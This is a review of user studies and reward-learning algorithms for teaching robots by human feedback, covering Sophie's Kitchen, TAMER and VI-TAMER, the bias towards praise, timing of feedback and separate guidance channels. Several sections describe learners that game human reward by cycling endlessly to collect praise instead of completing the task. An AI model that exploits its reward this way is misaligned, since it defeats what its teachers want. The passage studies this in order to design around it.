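# How People Teach Robots: What User Studies Find and What Reward-Learning Algorithms Assume

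## The teaching loop and what learning algorithms assume about teachers

Research on robot learning from human teachers aims to let people change what a robot does without programming it. A person may demonstrate a task, correct the robot's movements, answer its questions, or tell it that it did well or badly. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) uses a household robot to show why this is needed. Every house has its own layout and rules, such as keeping the red-handled knife out of the dishwasher because it will rust. No manufacturer can program all of these in beforehand, so someone in the house has to teach them to the robot.

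A learning algorithm cannot use the word "good" until its designer has decided what number the word stands for and which action that number applies to. Those decisions are assumptions about how people teach, and they may be wrong.

Teaching by feedback is a loop. The learner, a robot or a simulated agent, acts. The teacher watches and sends evaluative feedback, a positive or negative signal about that behaviour, through a reward channel such as a pair of keys or a slider. The learner updates its estimates and acts again, and the teacher looks for a change and decides what to signal next. The teacher can't see the update itself, so teachers judge from behaviour whether the robot has learned anything, as Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) point out in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*. A teacher may therefore notice an update long after it happened, or credit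 the robot with one that never took place.

Dallas and colleagues also grade teaching loops by how often the robot updates. At the lowest grade, it never updates, whatever the teacher does. The higher grades are, in order, a single update after the whole session, updates at milestones during it, and an update at every moment of the interaction. Among 20 published studies, they found no pure case of the top grade, only mixtures in which a robot learned continuously and took human feedback at certain moments. Much robot learning has no loop, because people record demonstrations and the robot learns from the stored data later. Baraka and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, argue that enthusiasm for huge pre-collected datasets has overshadowed interactive learning.

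### Rewards, returns and a cup on a shelf

Most of these algorithms come from reinforcement learning, in which a learner improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal. Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. The state is the situation as the learner represents it, here either "cup on table" or "cup in gripper". In the first state, the actions are to wait or to pick up the cup. In the second, they are to put it back or to place it on the shelf. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward is a number the learner receives after each action, say 1 for placing the cup on the shelf and 0 for everything else.

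What the learner maximises is the return, the sum of all later rewards, with each one shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.75, picking up the cup at once and then shelving it gives a return of 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Waiting one step first gives 0.75², or about 0.56, so it is better to start at once. With γ = 0, both plans have a return of 0, and the learner has no reason to pick up the cup. Such a learner is called myopic because it counts only the immediate reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the usual formal version, a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function, and a discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1.

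Q-learning is a standard way to find a good policy. The learner stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, its estimate of the return from taking that action and choosing the best-rated actions afterwards. After every step it adjusts the number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. If all the estimates start at 0 and α = 0.3, the first success raises the estimate for "place on shelf" to 0.3 and leaves "pick up" at 0. "Pick up" rises only on the next attempt, to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07. Because value spreads backwards one step at a time, a Q-learner can look as if it has learned nothing for quite a while.

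### A human signal as reward or as label

When a person with a slider replaces the programmed reward, the obvious approach is to use the person's signal as r in Q-learning and change nothing else. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found that most earlier systems did this, treating the human signal like any other feedback from the environment. To their knowledge, nobody had yet reported how people teach such a learner.

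The alternative is to use the signal as a label for the quality of an action. Someone who praises the arm for picking up the cup has already thought ahead to shelving it. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) describes evaluative feedback as already taking an action's long-term consequences into account, unlike ordinary reward. If a teacher gives 1 for the pick-up and 1 for the shelving, a Q-learner with γ = 0.75 values the pick-up at 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. This counts the shelving twice, because the teacher's praise for the pick-up already reflected it. Even in this small task, double counting can favour the wrong behaviour. If the teacher gives 1 for every pick-up and nothing when the arm puts the cup back, which the learner reads as 0, then picking the cup up and putting it back forever returns 1/(1 − 0.75²), or about 2.29. That is more than the 1.75 for shelving the cup and finishing. Whether a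 real learner gets stuck in this loop depends on how people give praise.

The best-known method of the second kind is TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They assume that the teacher has a function H(s, a), the feedback he or she would give for action a in state s. The learner builds an estimate of it, Ĥ, by regression, which means fitting a function to the examples seen so far. At each time step, the learner collects any new feedback h. If h is not zero, it computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) for the recent action and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error. It then predicts the feedback for each action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up predicted feedback over future steps. Ĥ need not match H in magnitude, as long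 as it ranks the actions in the same order.

A learner can act faster than its teacher can press a key. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, the learner acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each key press over the steps taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before it, assuming that no teacher reacts in under 0.2 seconds. They didn't need to spread credit in Tetris, where the learner took less than one action per second.

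Nine people taught Tetris learners and nineteen taught Mountain Car learners. None were told how the algorithm worked. After two practice runs, the Tetris teachers got their learners to clear about 66 lines per game by the third game. One of the self-taught algorithms that Knox and Stone list for comparison needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Others cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so the human-taught learners improved quickly at first but peaked at a much lower level.

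It is still an open question whether an algorithm should treat a teacher's feedback as something like reward or something like value. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) sorts the literature by which of the two each method assumes. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports that using real-time feedback directly as a frequent reward has worked better in some difficult visual tasks, which revives the older idea of feedback as reward. Its own method instead converts the raw scores within short stretches of time into preference comparisons, or judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better.

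### Six assumptions about the teacher

Whichever use a designer picks, the algorithm works as intended only if teachers behave in certain ways. Six assumptions about teachers' behavior recur, though not every algorithm makes all of them.

1. Feedback concerns what the learner has just done. Q-learning credits it to the last action. TAMER may spread it over several recent actions, but never over one still to come.

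2. Positive and negative feedback are mirror images. From a neutral start, a signal of 1 raises an estimate exactly as far as a signal of −1 lowers it.

3. The same action earns the same feedback however good the learner has become. Knox and Stone already doubted this. They conjectured that teachers raise their standards as the learner improves, which would make H a moving target, and they chose a model that could follow it, though they had not tested the conjecture. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did test the assumption and built a different algorithm, COACH, after finding it false.

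4. Errors are independent of one another. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a method called Advise in which each signal is correct with probability C. Suppose C is 0.8 and the learner starts with no opinion. One "good" makes the odds 4 to 1 that the action is right, and a second makes them 16 to 1. But if the teacher has misunderstood the task, the second "good" repeats the first mistake and the odds should stay where they were. Learning from demonstrations has had a similar habit: according to *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), earlier methods generally gave every teacher one fixed strategy and counted departures from it as noise.

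5. The supply is steady. *Pref-GUIDE* observes that earlier real-time methods typically assume continuous human involvement.

6. Silence is neutral. Algorithms disagree about what this means. For a Q-learner no signal is a reward of 0, and that can undo praise: if "place on shelf" stands at 0.3 and the next success meets with silence, the estimate falls to 0.21. TAMER makes no update at all, because the teacher may have looked away or stopped, satisfied with the result.

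### The design of Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz and colleagues studied whether human feedback can stand in for ordinary reward. They used a video game, Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. The kitchen has a shelf, a table and an oven, arranged in a ring around Sophie, and five objects: flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another. To bake the cake, she must put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters, which bring a reward of −1 and send her back to the start. The task has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each.

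Sophie learned by ordinary Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. The teacher could send a reward signal at any time, without pausing Sophie, by using the mouse to set a slider anywhere from −1 to 1 and then releasing it. If several signals arrived within one cycle, the algorithm used only the last one, so repeating a signal for emphasis had no extra effect.

Teachers could also click on an object while sending a signal. According to the instructions, this told Sophie that the message was about that object, but the algorithm applied these object-specific rewards to the whole state, like any other reward. The researchers included them so they could record both what a teacher meant and what the learner received, which could differ.

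Eighteen people took part. Their experience with machine learning averaged 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 7, with a wide spread, so they were not pure novices. The researchers told them they could only send Sophie feedback, not instruct her or act for her. Each person taught for as long as they thought necessary. The experimenter then tested how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone and paid the person $5 to $10 according to the score. The game logged every action and reward with its time, so the researchers could calculate, for example, the share of rewards that were positive. A questionnaire and an informal interview followed. A software error cut four sessions short on the first day, so some analyses include only 13 people.

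Everyone taught the same learner under the same instructions, so the study can show what teachers do and when, but not what would make them teach differently. To find that out, Thomaz and colleagues planned follow-up studies with altered versions of Sophie.

### What other designs can show

Simulated robots cost less than physical ones and cannot injure participants. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a study in which participants watched a simulated arm because some of the methods being compared made it move erratically. The researchers then combined the participants' spoken or written corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm and ran the learning offline. This tests whether corrections gathered at a screen are useful for a physical arm, but not whether people standing next to the arm would have made the same corrections.

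*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) reports on doctors, nurses, therapists, relatives and friends of older adults who taught a pair of real robot arms in a home environment at Georgia Tech, over up to three visits. One group skipped the first visit, when the others practiced teaching, so the researchers could compare teachers with and without that experience. Repeated visits also help with what Chernova and Thomaz call novelty effects. Many participants have never encountered a robot, and the novelty of the first encounter can obscure what the study is meant to measure.

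Studies also differ in where the teacher works. Sophie's 18 teachers came to the laboratory, although people could also play over the internet, according to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page. An online study can reach more people, but the experimenter gives up control over their surroundings and can hardly tell whether a silent teacher is thinking or doing something else.

In several of the studies that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, the robot followed a script instead of learning, and people still exaggerated their demonstrations and changed their timing in response to its gaze and apparent attention. Scripting lets the researcher hold the robot's behaviour fixed. When a robot learns, each teacher's early feedback changes its later behaviour, so two participants soon face different robots, and it becomes hard to tell whether a difference in teaching came from the person or the robot.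 However, a scripted study cannot show that the teaching would have worked.

Some evaluations use a program as the teacher instead of a person. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* notes that Advise first outperformed other methods on synthetic feedback, in 2013, and was then tested with human trainers in 2015. Success with a synthetic teacher whose errors are independent is no evidence for the fourth assumption, because the programmer made those errors independent.

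Chernova and Thomaz describe two basic ways to compare algorithms. Each participant can teach only one version of the robot, or each can teach all of them. In the second case, the researcher has to vary the order, because people get better at teaching with practice. Chernova and Thomaz also advise against relying on questionnaires alone. Participants may be reluctant to criticise a robot in front of the people who built it, but this reluctance doesn't affect logs of errors and teaching time.

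## Why people reward more than they punish, and what it does to the learner

The 18 people who taught the robot Sophie to bake a cake praised her more than they punished her. On average, 69.8% of a teacher's rewards were positive. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that 16 of the 18 already leaned positive in the first quarter of their sessions, well before Sophie behaved correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' first explanation, that teachers praised Sophie more because she improved.

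Knox and Stone also went back to their records of 46 people teaching TAMER learners, 27 in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car, and added up each person's positive and negative feedback. The positive total was larger for 45 of them, and the two totals were equal for the other. Eight of the Tetris teachers gave more praise than punishment even though their learners couldn't clear ten lines a game, and many of those learners averaged less than one.

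According to *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), the lean towards positive feedback in earlier TAMER tests grew as the robot got better. A count over a whole session therefore mixes earned praise with any bias present from the start, so the first-quarter count is better evidence of that bias.

*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) found a less lopsided split when 14 people taught a learner by speaking to it. Positive feedback clearly outnumbered negative feedback across the group, but only five of the 14 individually gave significantly more positive feedback, in the statistical sense. The teachers also spoke louder when the feedback was negative, which a simple count misses because it gives an emphatic "no" the same weight as a mild "yes".

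### Encouragement, beliefs about praise, and punishment without effect

Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people treat Sophie as a pupil who needs motivation, and may feel bad about punishing her. If so, some of the praise is encouragement rather than a judgement of her last action. One follow-up let teachers give encouragement separately, by rewarding the robot directly instead of rewarding what was going on in the kitchen. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a 2008 paper by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that this evened out the positive and negative rewards. This would be expected if some of the extra positive rewards had been encouragement, but the summary gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how many were.

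Some participants also said in interviews that they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Nothing in her algorithm supports this, since Q-learning treats praise and punishment symmetrically. The interviews can't show whether this belief caused participants to praise more. Testing that would require telling half the teachers that punishment works just as well and seeing whether they punish more than the other half.

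People may also have given up on punishment because it seemed to do nothing. A Q-learner does not react immediately to a reward, whether positive or negative. A teacher who punishes the robot expects it to stop or correct itself, so a robot that carries on seems to be ignoring the feedback. The lack of reaction hardly matters after praise, because the teacher wasn't asking for a change.

*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) describes a version of Sophie that did react to negative reward. If the last reward was below −0.25 and the last action was reversible, she undid the action by putting down what she had just picked up or turning back the way she had come. Using one object on another, such as flour on the bowl, was not reversible. The reward still changed her estimates in the usual way.

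Thomaz compared this version with the original in a study of 97 online players. With the undo response, the average number of failed attempts during training fell from 6.94 to 4.37, and the number before the first success fell from 6.4 to 3.87. Sophie also visited significantly fewer distinct states. Total actions dropped from about 256 to 224, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.095).

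Undoing a punished action therefore helped learning. MacQuarrie adds that it helped people feel the robot wasn't ignoring their punishment. But neither result shows whether people then punished more, as the explanation predicts. Some evidence also suggests that the explanation is incomplete. A TAMER learner picks actions by the feedback it predicts, so punishment can change its behaviour quickly, yet nearly all of Knox and Stone's TAMER teachers gave more praise than punishment. The encouragement explanation has the most direct experimental support of the three, but all three could be partly true.

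### How praise can keep a learner from its goal

Praising more than punishing becomes a problem when the learner adds up future rewards and the task ends at the goal. The learner can then collect more reward by never finishing, as with the cup that never reached the shelf.

Suppose a robot is walking down a corridor to a door, and reaching the door ends the episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task. The teacher gives 1 for each step towards the door and 0 for a step back. One step from the door, the robot can finish and earn 1. Or it can step back, step forward, step back again and so on for ever. The backward steps earn 0 and the forward steps earn 1, so with a discount factor of γ the return from this is

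0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + 0 + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

The return from cycling is γ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 that is 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74, compared with 1 for finishing, so a robot that maximises its return will never go through the door. Cycling has the higher return whenever γ² + γ − 1 > 0, which holds for every γ above about 0.618.

The teacher can try to stop the cycling by punishing the backward step. With a penalty of p, cycling returns (γ − p)/(1 − γ²), so finishing is at least as good only if p ≥ γ² + γ − 1.

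| Discount factor | Return from finishing | Return from cycling without a penalty | Smallest penalty that removes the advantage of cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | none needed |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.75 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited | 1 |

At γ = 0.9, a teacher who gives −1 for every backward step is safe. One who punishes only seven backward steps in ten gives an average penalty of 0.7 per step, which is just too little. A teacher with a positive bias can therefore harm learning without ever praising the wrong action, by punishing it less reliably than he or she praises the right one.

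A bigger reward at the door would also work, but at γ = 0.99 it would have to be about 50 times as large as the reward for an ordinary step, and at γ = 1 no finite reward would be large enough. Small built-in penalties don't help much. Thomaz gave Sophie a penalty of 0.04 in every state except the goal, to encourage short solutions. In the corridor, with Sophie's discount factor of 0.75, the same penalty would only lower the return for cycling from 1.71 to about 1.55.

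A learner can keep collecting reward by repeating any loop of actions that returns to its start with a positive total. For example, it can walk in circles if the teacher rewards most of the steps. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem and first described it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, an earlier conference paper. A related problem occurs in systems that add the teacher's reward to a programmed one. According to *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the surplus of positive reward leads learners to favour the human's rewards over the task's.

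### Task success at different discount factors

Designers had already mostly avoided the worst cases, apparently without naming the reason. Knox and Stone were the first to point out that systems learning from human reward tend to use lower discount factors than systems with programmed rewards, where the factor is rarely below 0.9. In the human-reward systems they found 0.7, 0.75 (twice, once for Sophie) and 0.9 (twice), and TAMER in effect uses 0. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 0.13 of its value.

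To test whether low discount factors (γ) were necessary, Knox and Stone ran six experiments. In one, they used each of the feedback models that TAMER had learned from the 19 Mountain Car teachers as the reward function for a new learner, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each learner trained for 4,000 episodes. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone watched learners trained on five of the models at γ = 1. All five went round in circles and collected more predicted praise than the learners that reached the goal.

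A weakness of this experiment is that the teachers had been teaching a myopic learner and may have adapted their feedback to it. They might have given different feedback to a learner that looked further ahead.

So Knox and Stone built a learner that people could teach live at any discount factor, VI-TAMER. It learns a model of the teacher's feedback, Ĥ, just as TAMER does, but treats the predictions as rewards and plans ahead with them. The planning method is value iteration, which sweeps through all the states again and again and sets the value of each to

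V(s) ← max [ Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

where s′ is again the new state and the maximum runs over the actions. VI-TAMER made about 40 sweeps per time step, so its behaviour was nearly always close to the best possible for the current feedback model. If it failed at the task, the fault lay in what it was maximising, and poor planning was not a plausible excuse.

People recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell maze, using one key for reward and another for punishment. The shortest route took 19 steps. Knox and Stone randomly assigned the teachers to a discount factor (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and 42 teachers remained after exclusions. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Significantly more learners reached the water all five times at γ = 0 than at 0.9 or 1, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Within each group, the learners that never reached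 the water had received the most positive feedback.

Knox and Stone then searched each teacher's feedback model for a loop through the maze whose total feedback was positive. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83.3%). Even among teachers who had given mostly punishment, half had left such a loop.

The same experiment contains the clearest exception to the positive bias. Overall, two thirds of the teachers gave more positive than negative feedback. All ten did at γ = 0 and five of eight did at 0.7, but at 0.99 and 1 most teachers gave mainly punishment. These last two groups had only seven people each, and a learner that walks in circles gives its teacher more to punish. Knox and Stone suspect that the teachers were also adapting to what worked. One person in the 0.9 group wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." With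 Sophie, punishment may have been the signal that seemed to have no effect. If people come to favour whichever key gets a response, the balance of feedback depends on the learner as well as on the teacher's politeness.

### Sending the learner back to the start

A discount factor of 0 prevents these cycles, but the teacher then has to judge every action, because the learner can't value an action for what it leads to. Knox and Stone therefore looked for a way to keep a high discount factor.

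They solved this by changing what happens at the goal. In the episodic version of the maze, reaching the water ended the episode, so the learner could earn no more praise. In the continuing version, the learner treated the goal as leading back to the start, where it could earn more. In the corridor example, a robot that keeps walking to the door now earns 1 on every step, a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 at γ = 0.9, while cycling still earns only 4.74. A general surplus of praise is now harmless, because adding the same amount to every step's reward raises the return of all behaviours equally if none of them ever ends.

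After exclusions, 107 teachers remained. In the continuing version, success rates were similar at every discount factor below 1 and highest at 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first success in teaching a learner to plan far ahead from human reward alone.

The far-sighted learners had also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained learners from each of ten cells that were off the best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 found the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of those 19 still reached the goal, compared with one of 12 at γ = 1, one of 14 at γ = 0.9, and none at lower values. The learners at 0.99 may have visited more of the maze during training, which could have helped them in the first test, but a high discount factor still has a real benefit.

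### Where the cycles come back

VI-TAMER could update every state 40 times per step because the task had only 30 states. Sophie's kitchen has far more, and a physical robot faces even more. Practical algorithms such as Q-learning mostly update states near the learner's current position. Knox and Stone call this local bias, and they built a variant of VI-TAMER with the same bias by having it plan only along 40-step paths from the learner's current position.

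Even in the continuing maze, this variant did much worse at γ = 0.99. It took 272 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone think that positive feedback is again the cause. All values start at 0, and praise raises the values of cells the learner has already visited. Those cells then have higher values than unexplored ones, so the learner turns back towards them, and each return raises their values further. As long as the learner stays away from the goal, the teacher can't reward it for getting close.

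Starting all values higher would make unexplored cells look attractive, but the learner would then spend a long time exploring against its teacher's wishes and would seem unable to learn. A milder version, which starts from an estimate of the average reward, might work, but Knox and Stone did not test it.

They also reran the Mountain Car models in a continuing version of the task, using a learner with the same local bias. This learner did better than in the episodic version at every discount factor of 0.3 or higher, but its performance still declined above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

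Their last experiment added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. Without it, a teacher in the episodic version could avoid the problem by only punishing, since the learner would then head straight for the water, the only exit. The pit made the nearest exit a failure. VI-TAMER in the continuing version again did best. In the episodic version, the variant with local bias beat VI-TAMER on some measures, probably because the variant was worse at finding the positive cycles.

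Discarding praise and learning from punishment alone can also go wrong. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reviews work that reads feedback from signals such as brain activity. Most of these systems detect only negative responses and treat their absence as either positive or neutral. If they treat it as positive, every step that draws no negative response earns a reward, and a learner that plans ahead can keep collecting rewards by going in circles.

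Knox and Stone advised using myopic learners for applications and keeping far-sighted ones for research. More recent methods change the signal instead. *Pref-GUIDE* works from comparisons, so scoring everything a little too high doesn't affect what it learns. A far-sighted learner may still cycle, however, because adding a constant to every reward leaves comparisons between stretches of equal length unchanged. Those comparisons therefore cannot establish whether the reward for an ordinary step is slightly positive or slightly negative. In a task that ends at the goal, that difference can determine whether the learner finishes or cycles.

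## Rewards given for what the robot should do next

Praise that comes too early can mislead a learner, just as too much praise can. A teacher who wants the robot Sophie to pick up a bowl may reward the bowl before Sophie has touched it, to point it out. This reward is guidance about what the learner should do next. Q-learning has no way to represent guidance, so it credits the reward to Sophie's last action.

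### How praise for a bowl strengthens something else

Suppose Sophie is facing the shelf and has just put the flour back on it. All her estimates are still 0. The teacher wants her to take the bowl next, so he clicks on the bowl and sends a reward of 1. With Sophie's learning rate of 0.3 and discount factor of 0.75, the update is

Q(holding flour, put down flour) ← 0 + 0.3 [1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0] = 0.3

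The estimate for picking up the bowl is still 0, like the estimate for every other action Sophie can take now, so she is no more likely to pick it up than before.

If she happens to pick up the flour again, things get worse. Picking it up earns nothing, but it leads to a state whose best action now stands at 0.3, so its own estimate rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07. A learner that always takes the best-rated action will now prefer the flour to the bowl. Once it holds the flour, it will put it down again. If the teacher responds by rewarding the bowl a second time, the estimate for putting down the flour goes up to about 0.53. He has created a positive reward cycle by trying to point at a bowl. (Sophie chose at random among actions with nearly equal estimates, so in her case it might take a few repetitions before so small a gap mattered.)

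### What the object rewards show

Sophie's teachers could attach a reward to a particular object, which let Thomaz and colleagues check whether people used rewards to guide Sophie's next action. Object rewards meant as feedback should have been about the last object Sophie had used. For 8 of the 18 teachers, fewer than half of their object rewards were.

Either guidance or confusion would explain this. Some teachers said in the interviews that they hadn't understood how Sophie interpreted the object rewards, and people who click without a clear purpose will also reward objects other than the last one.

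The researchers therefore singled out a much less ambiguous case, a positive reward for the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf and Sophie was facing it. Both objects start there empty and become useful when the bowl holds ingredients and the tray holds batter, so nothing has yet been achieved that a teacher would praise. The reward only makes sense as a suggestion to use the object. Fifteen of the 18 teachers gave such rewards, and for well over half of the 18, they made up a substantial share of all bowl and tray rewards.

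In interviews, the teachers explained their intentions, which the logs don't record. Many said they had used object rewards to indicate which object Sophie should use next, or which she should attend to or avoid. Some added that this "didn't seem to work", and it didn't, because the algorithm ignored which object they rewarded. Many teachers later stopped giving these rewards.

These measures cover object rewards only. For ordinary rewards, the log recorded the size and time but not what the reward was about, so we can't tell how many of them were also meant to guide the robot's next action. The set-up also encouraged guidance, because people weren't allowed to tell Sophie what to do and the interface let them point to objects. The study shows that people will use rewards to guide a robot when they have no other way to do it, but it doesn't show whether they would still do so if they had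 a separate way to give guidance.

Punishment can also be about what the robot should do next. Thomaz and Breazeal (2007), in *Asymmetric interpretations of positive and negative human feedback*, describe negative feedback as being about both the past and intentions for future action. The version of Sophie that undid a punished action fits this reading, because a teacher who punishes her for picking up the spoon probably also wants her to put it down.

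### A separate channel for guidance

After the first study of Sophie, Thomaz and Breazeal let teachers give guidance as well as rewards, in a method called Interactive Reinforcement Learning. Suay (2016) describes how it works. The teacher still gives rewards with the left mouse button, and gives guidance by right-clicking on an object. The learner pauses briefly before each action, and if guidance arrives, it chooses only among actions that involve that object. Guidance does not change any estimates. In the example above, a right-click on the bowl would leave the estimate for "put down flour" at 0 and make Sophie do something with the bowl, which the teacher could then reward as usual.

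With the guidance channel, Sophie's teachers needed fewer trials, or attempts to bake the cake, and Sophie explored fewer states. According to Suay, the number of trials fell by an average of 49% for non-experts and 30% for experts. The reduction was presumably smaller for experts because they wasted fewer trials without guidance.

Suay and Chernova (2011) ran the first test on a physical robot, in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. A Nao, a small humanoid robot, had to photograph magnetic objects, pick them up and sort them into two cups. The teacher watched through a webcam and could click on one of five regions of the picture, which narrowed the robot's choice from 11 actions to between two and five. The researchers never narrowed it to one, because that would have been equivalent to a demonstration, and the robot would have learned little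 about situations the teacher hadn't led it into.

They also varied the size of the task. In the small version, the robot classed each object simply as plain or patterned, which gave 360 possible states. In the large version it used four visual measurements, which gave 6,480. Two objects of the same type could then look different to the robot, and it had to learn to treat them alike. These are the averages of three runs per condition:

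| | Small, rewards only | Small, with guidance | Large, rewards only | Large, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (minutes) | 18 | 14 | 55 | 31 |
| Actions taken | 135 | 82 | 367 | 201 |
| States visited | 22 | 11 | 69 | 43 |
| Sum of rewards | −45 | 17 | −75 | 58 |

Suay concludes that guidance helps more as the state space grows. The training times support this, since guidance reduced them by 22% in the small version and 44% in the large one. (Suay's text gives the first figure as 28%, but the averages give 22%.) The reductions in the number of actions were closer, at 39% and 45%. The number of states visited fell more in the small version, by about 48%, than in the large one, by 38%. With three runs per condition, these differences could easily be due to chance.

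Suay also did all the teaching, after plenty of practice, and calls this a best case. The study shows that the method can work on a physical robot, but it gives little evidence of how much an ordinary teacher would gain.

The last row of the table is relevant to the positive bias in feedback. The same person followed the same rules for giving rewards in both cases, but the total reward was negative without guidance and positive with it, because the guided robot made fewer mistakes.

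### Signals that arrive late

The opposite timing problem occurs when a fast learner moves on before its teacher can react. Q-learning would then credit the reward to the newer action. Knox and Stone note that slowing down a simulation can change the character of the task, and that slowing down a physical system such as a helicopter may be impossible.

Corrections can arrive late too. In a later study by Suay, 31 people taught a Nao to remove small crawling toy bugs from a table, using three methods for up to ten minutes each. In one method, the teacher could correct a wrong action by choosing the right one, but only until the next action began. Several people responded too late, after the bugs had moved, so the robot stored their corrections with the wrong situations, which corrupted some of its training data.

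TAMER, as in Mountain Car, spreads a late signal over several recent actions. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used it on Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels. They assumed that a button press refers to some moment between 0.8 and 0.2 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. In mathematical terms, the delay has a probability density f of 1/0.6, or about 1.67 per second, inside the window and 0 outside it. If an action lasted from time a to time b, counted from the button press, its share of the credit is the area under f between those times:

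share = ∫ₐᵇ f(t) dt

Suppose each action lasts 0.3 seconds and the teacher presses the button 0.1 seconds after the current one began.

| Action | When it happened, relative to the button press | Time inside the window | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current action | −0.1 to 0.2 s | none | 0 |
| One action earlier | −0.4 to −0.1 s | 0.2 s | 1/3 |
| Two actions earlier | −0.7 to −0.4 s | 0.3 s | 1/2 |
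| Three actions earlier | −1.0 to −0.7 s | 0.1 s | 1/6 |

Each share counts towards the feedback the learner predicts for that action in that state, so one press also rewards some actions the teacher didn't mean to reward. These errors should matter less as feedback accumulates, because an action the teacher regularly praises should fall inside the window nearly every time, while the actions around it vary.

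Nexi's actions lasted 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, so the whole window often fell within a single action. Feedback could still be credited to the wrong action, because the robot's movement lagged behind each change of action. Nexi might already have switched from going forward to turning right while the teacher still saw it going forward. The researchers chose action lengths that gave the teacher enough time to see and judge each action. They also made Nexi repeat its last action when several had equal predictions, so that it changed actions less often. Knox trained all the behaviours himself, so it is unclear how well these adjustments would work for other people.

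### Why the window cannot handle anticipation

TAMER's density is 0 for every moment after the signal, so a reward meant for the next action goes entirely to earlier actions. The same happens in Q-learning, except that TAMER may divide the reward among several actions.

Extending the window into the future would give some of the credit from every late signal to an action the teacher hadn't seen yet. A more basic problem is that the window can only divide credit among actions the learner takes. If the teacher rewards the bowl and Sophie then picks up the spoon, a longer window would credit picking up the spoon, because the action the teacher was rewarding never happened.

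Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, address part of this problem by having the robot, Nexi, say the name of its next action, such as "left" or "right", while it carries out the current one. The teacher has two buttons for judging what Nexi has done and two for judging what it has announced. A second credit window, running in parallel with the first, spreads the feedback on announcements over the recently announced actions, pairing each action with the state in which Nexi predicts it will take it. Both kinds of feedback train the same model.

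They compare this with seeing a child walk towards a dangerous street. The child hasn't done anything wrong yet, but most people would shout, because they can tell what is about to happen. A robot that can learn from a warning like this doesn't have to cause an accident to learn to avoid one. Even after harmless mistakes, Nexi needed considerable time to get back to where it had been.

The 2012 paper describes a prototype and was written before training with and without the extra buttons had been compared, so it is better evidence that the design can be built than that it helps teachers. The design also only lets people approve or reject the robot's own plan. A teacher can tell Nexi not to go left, but has no button for suggesting an action Nexi hasn't proposed.

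### Instructions and what people would choose

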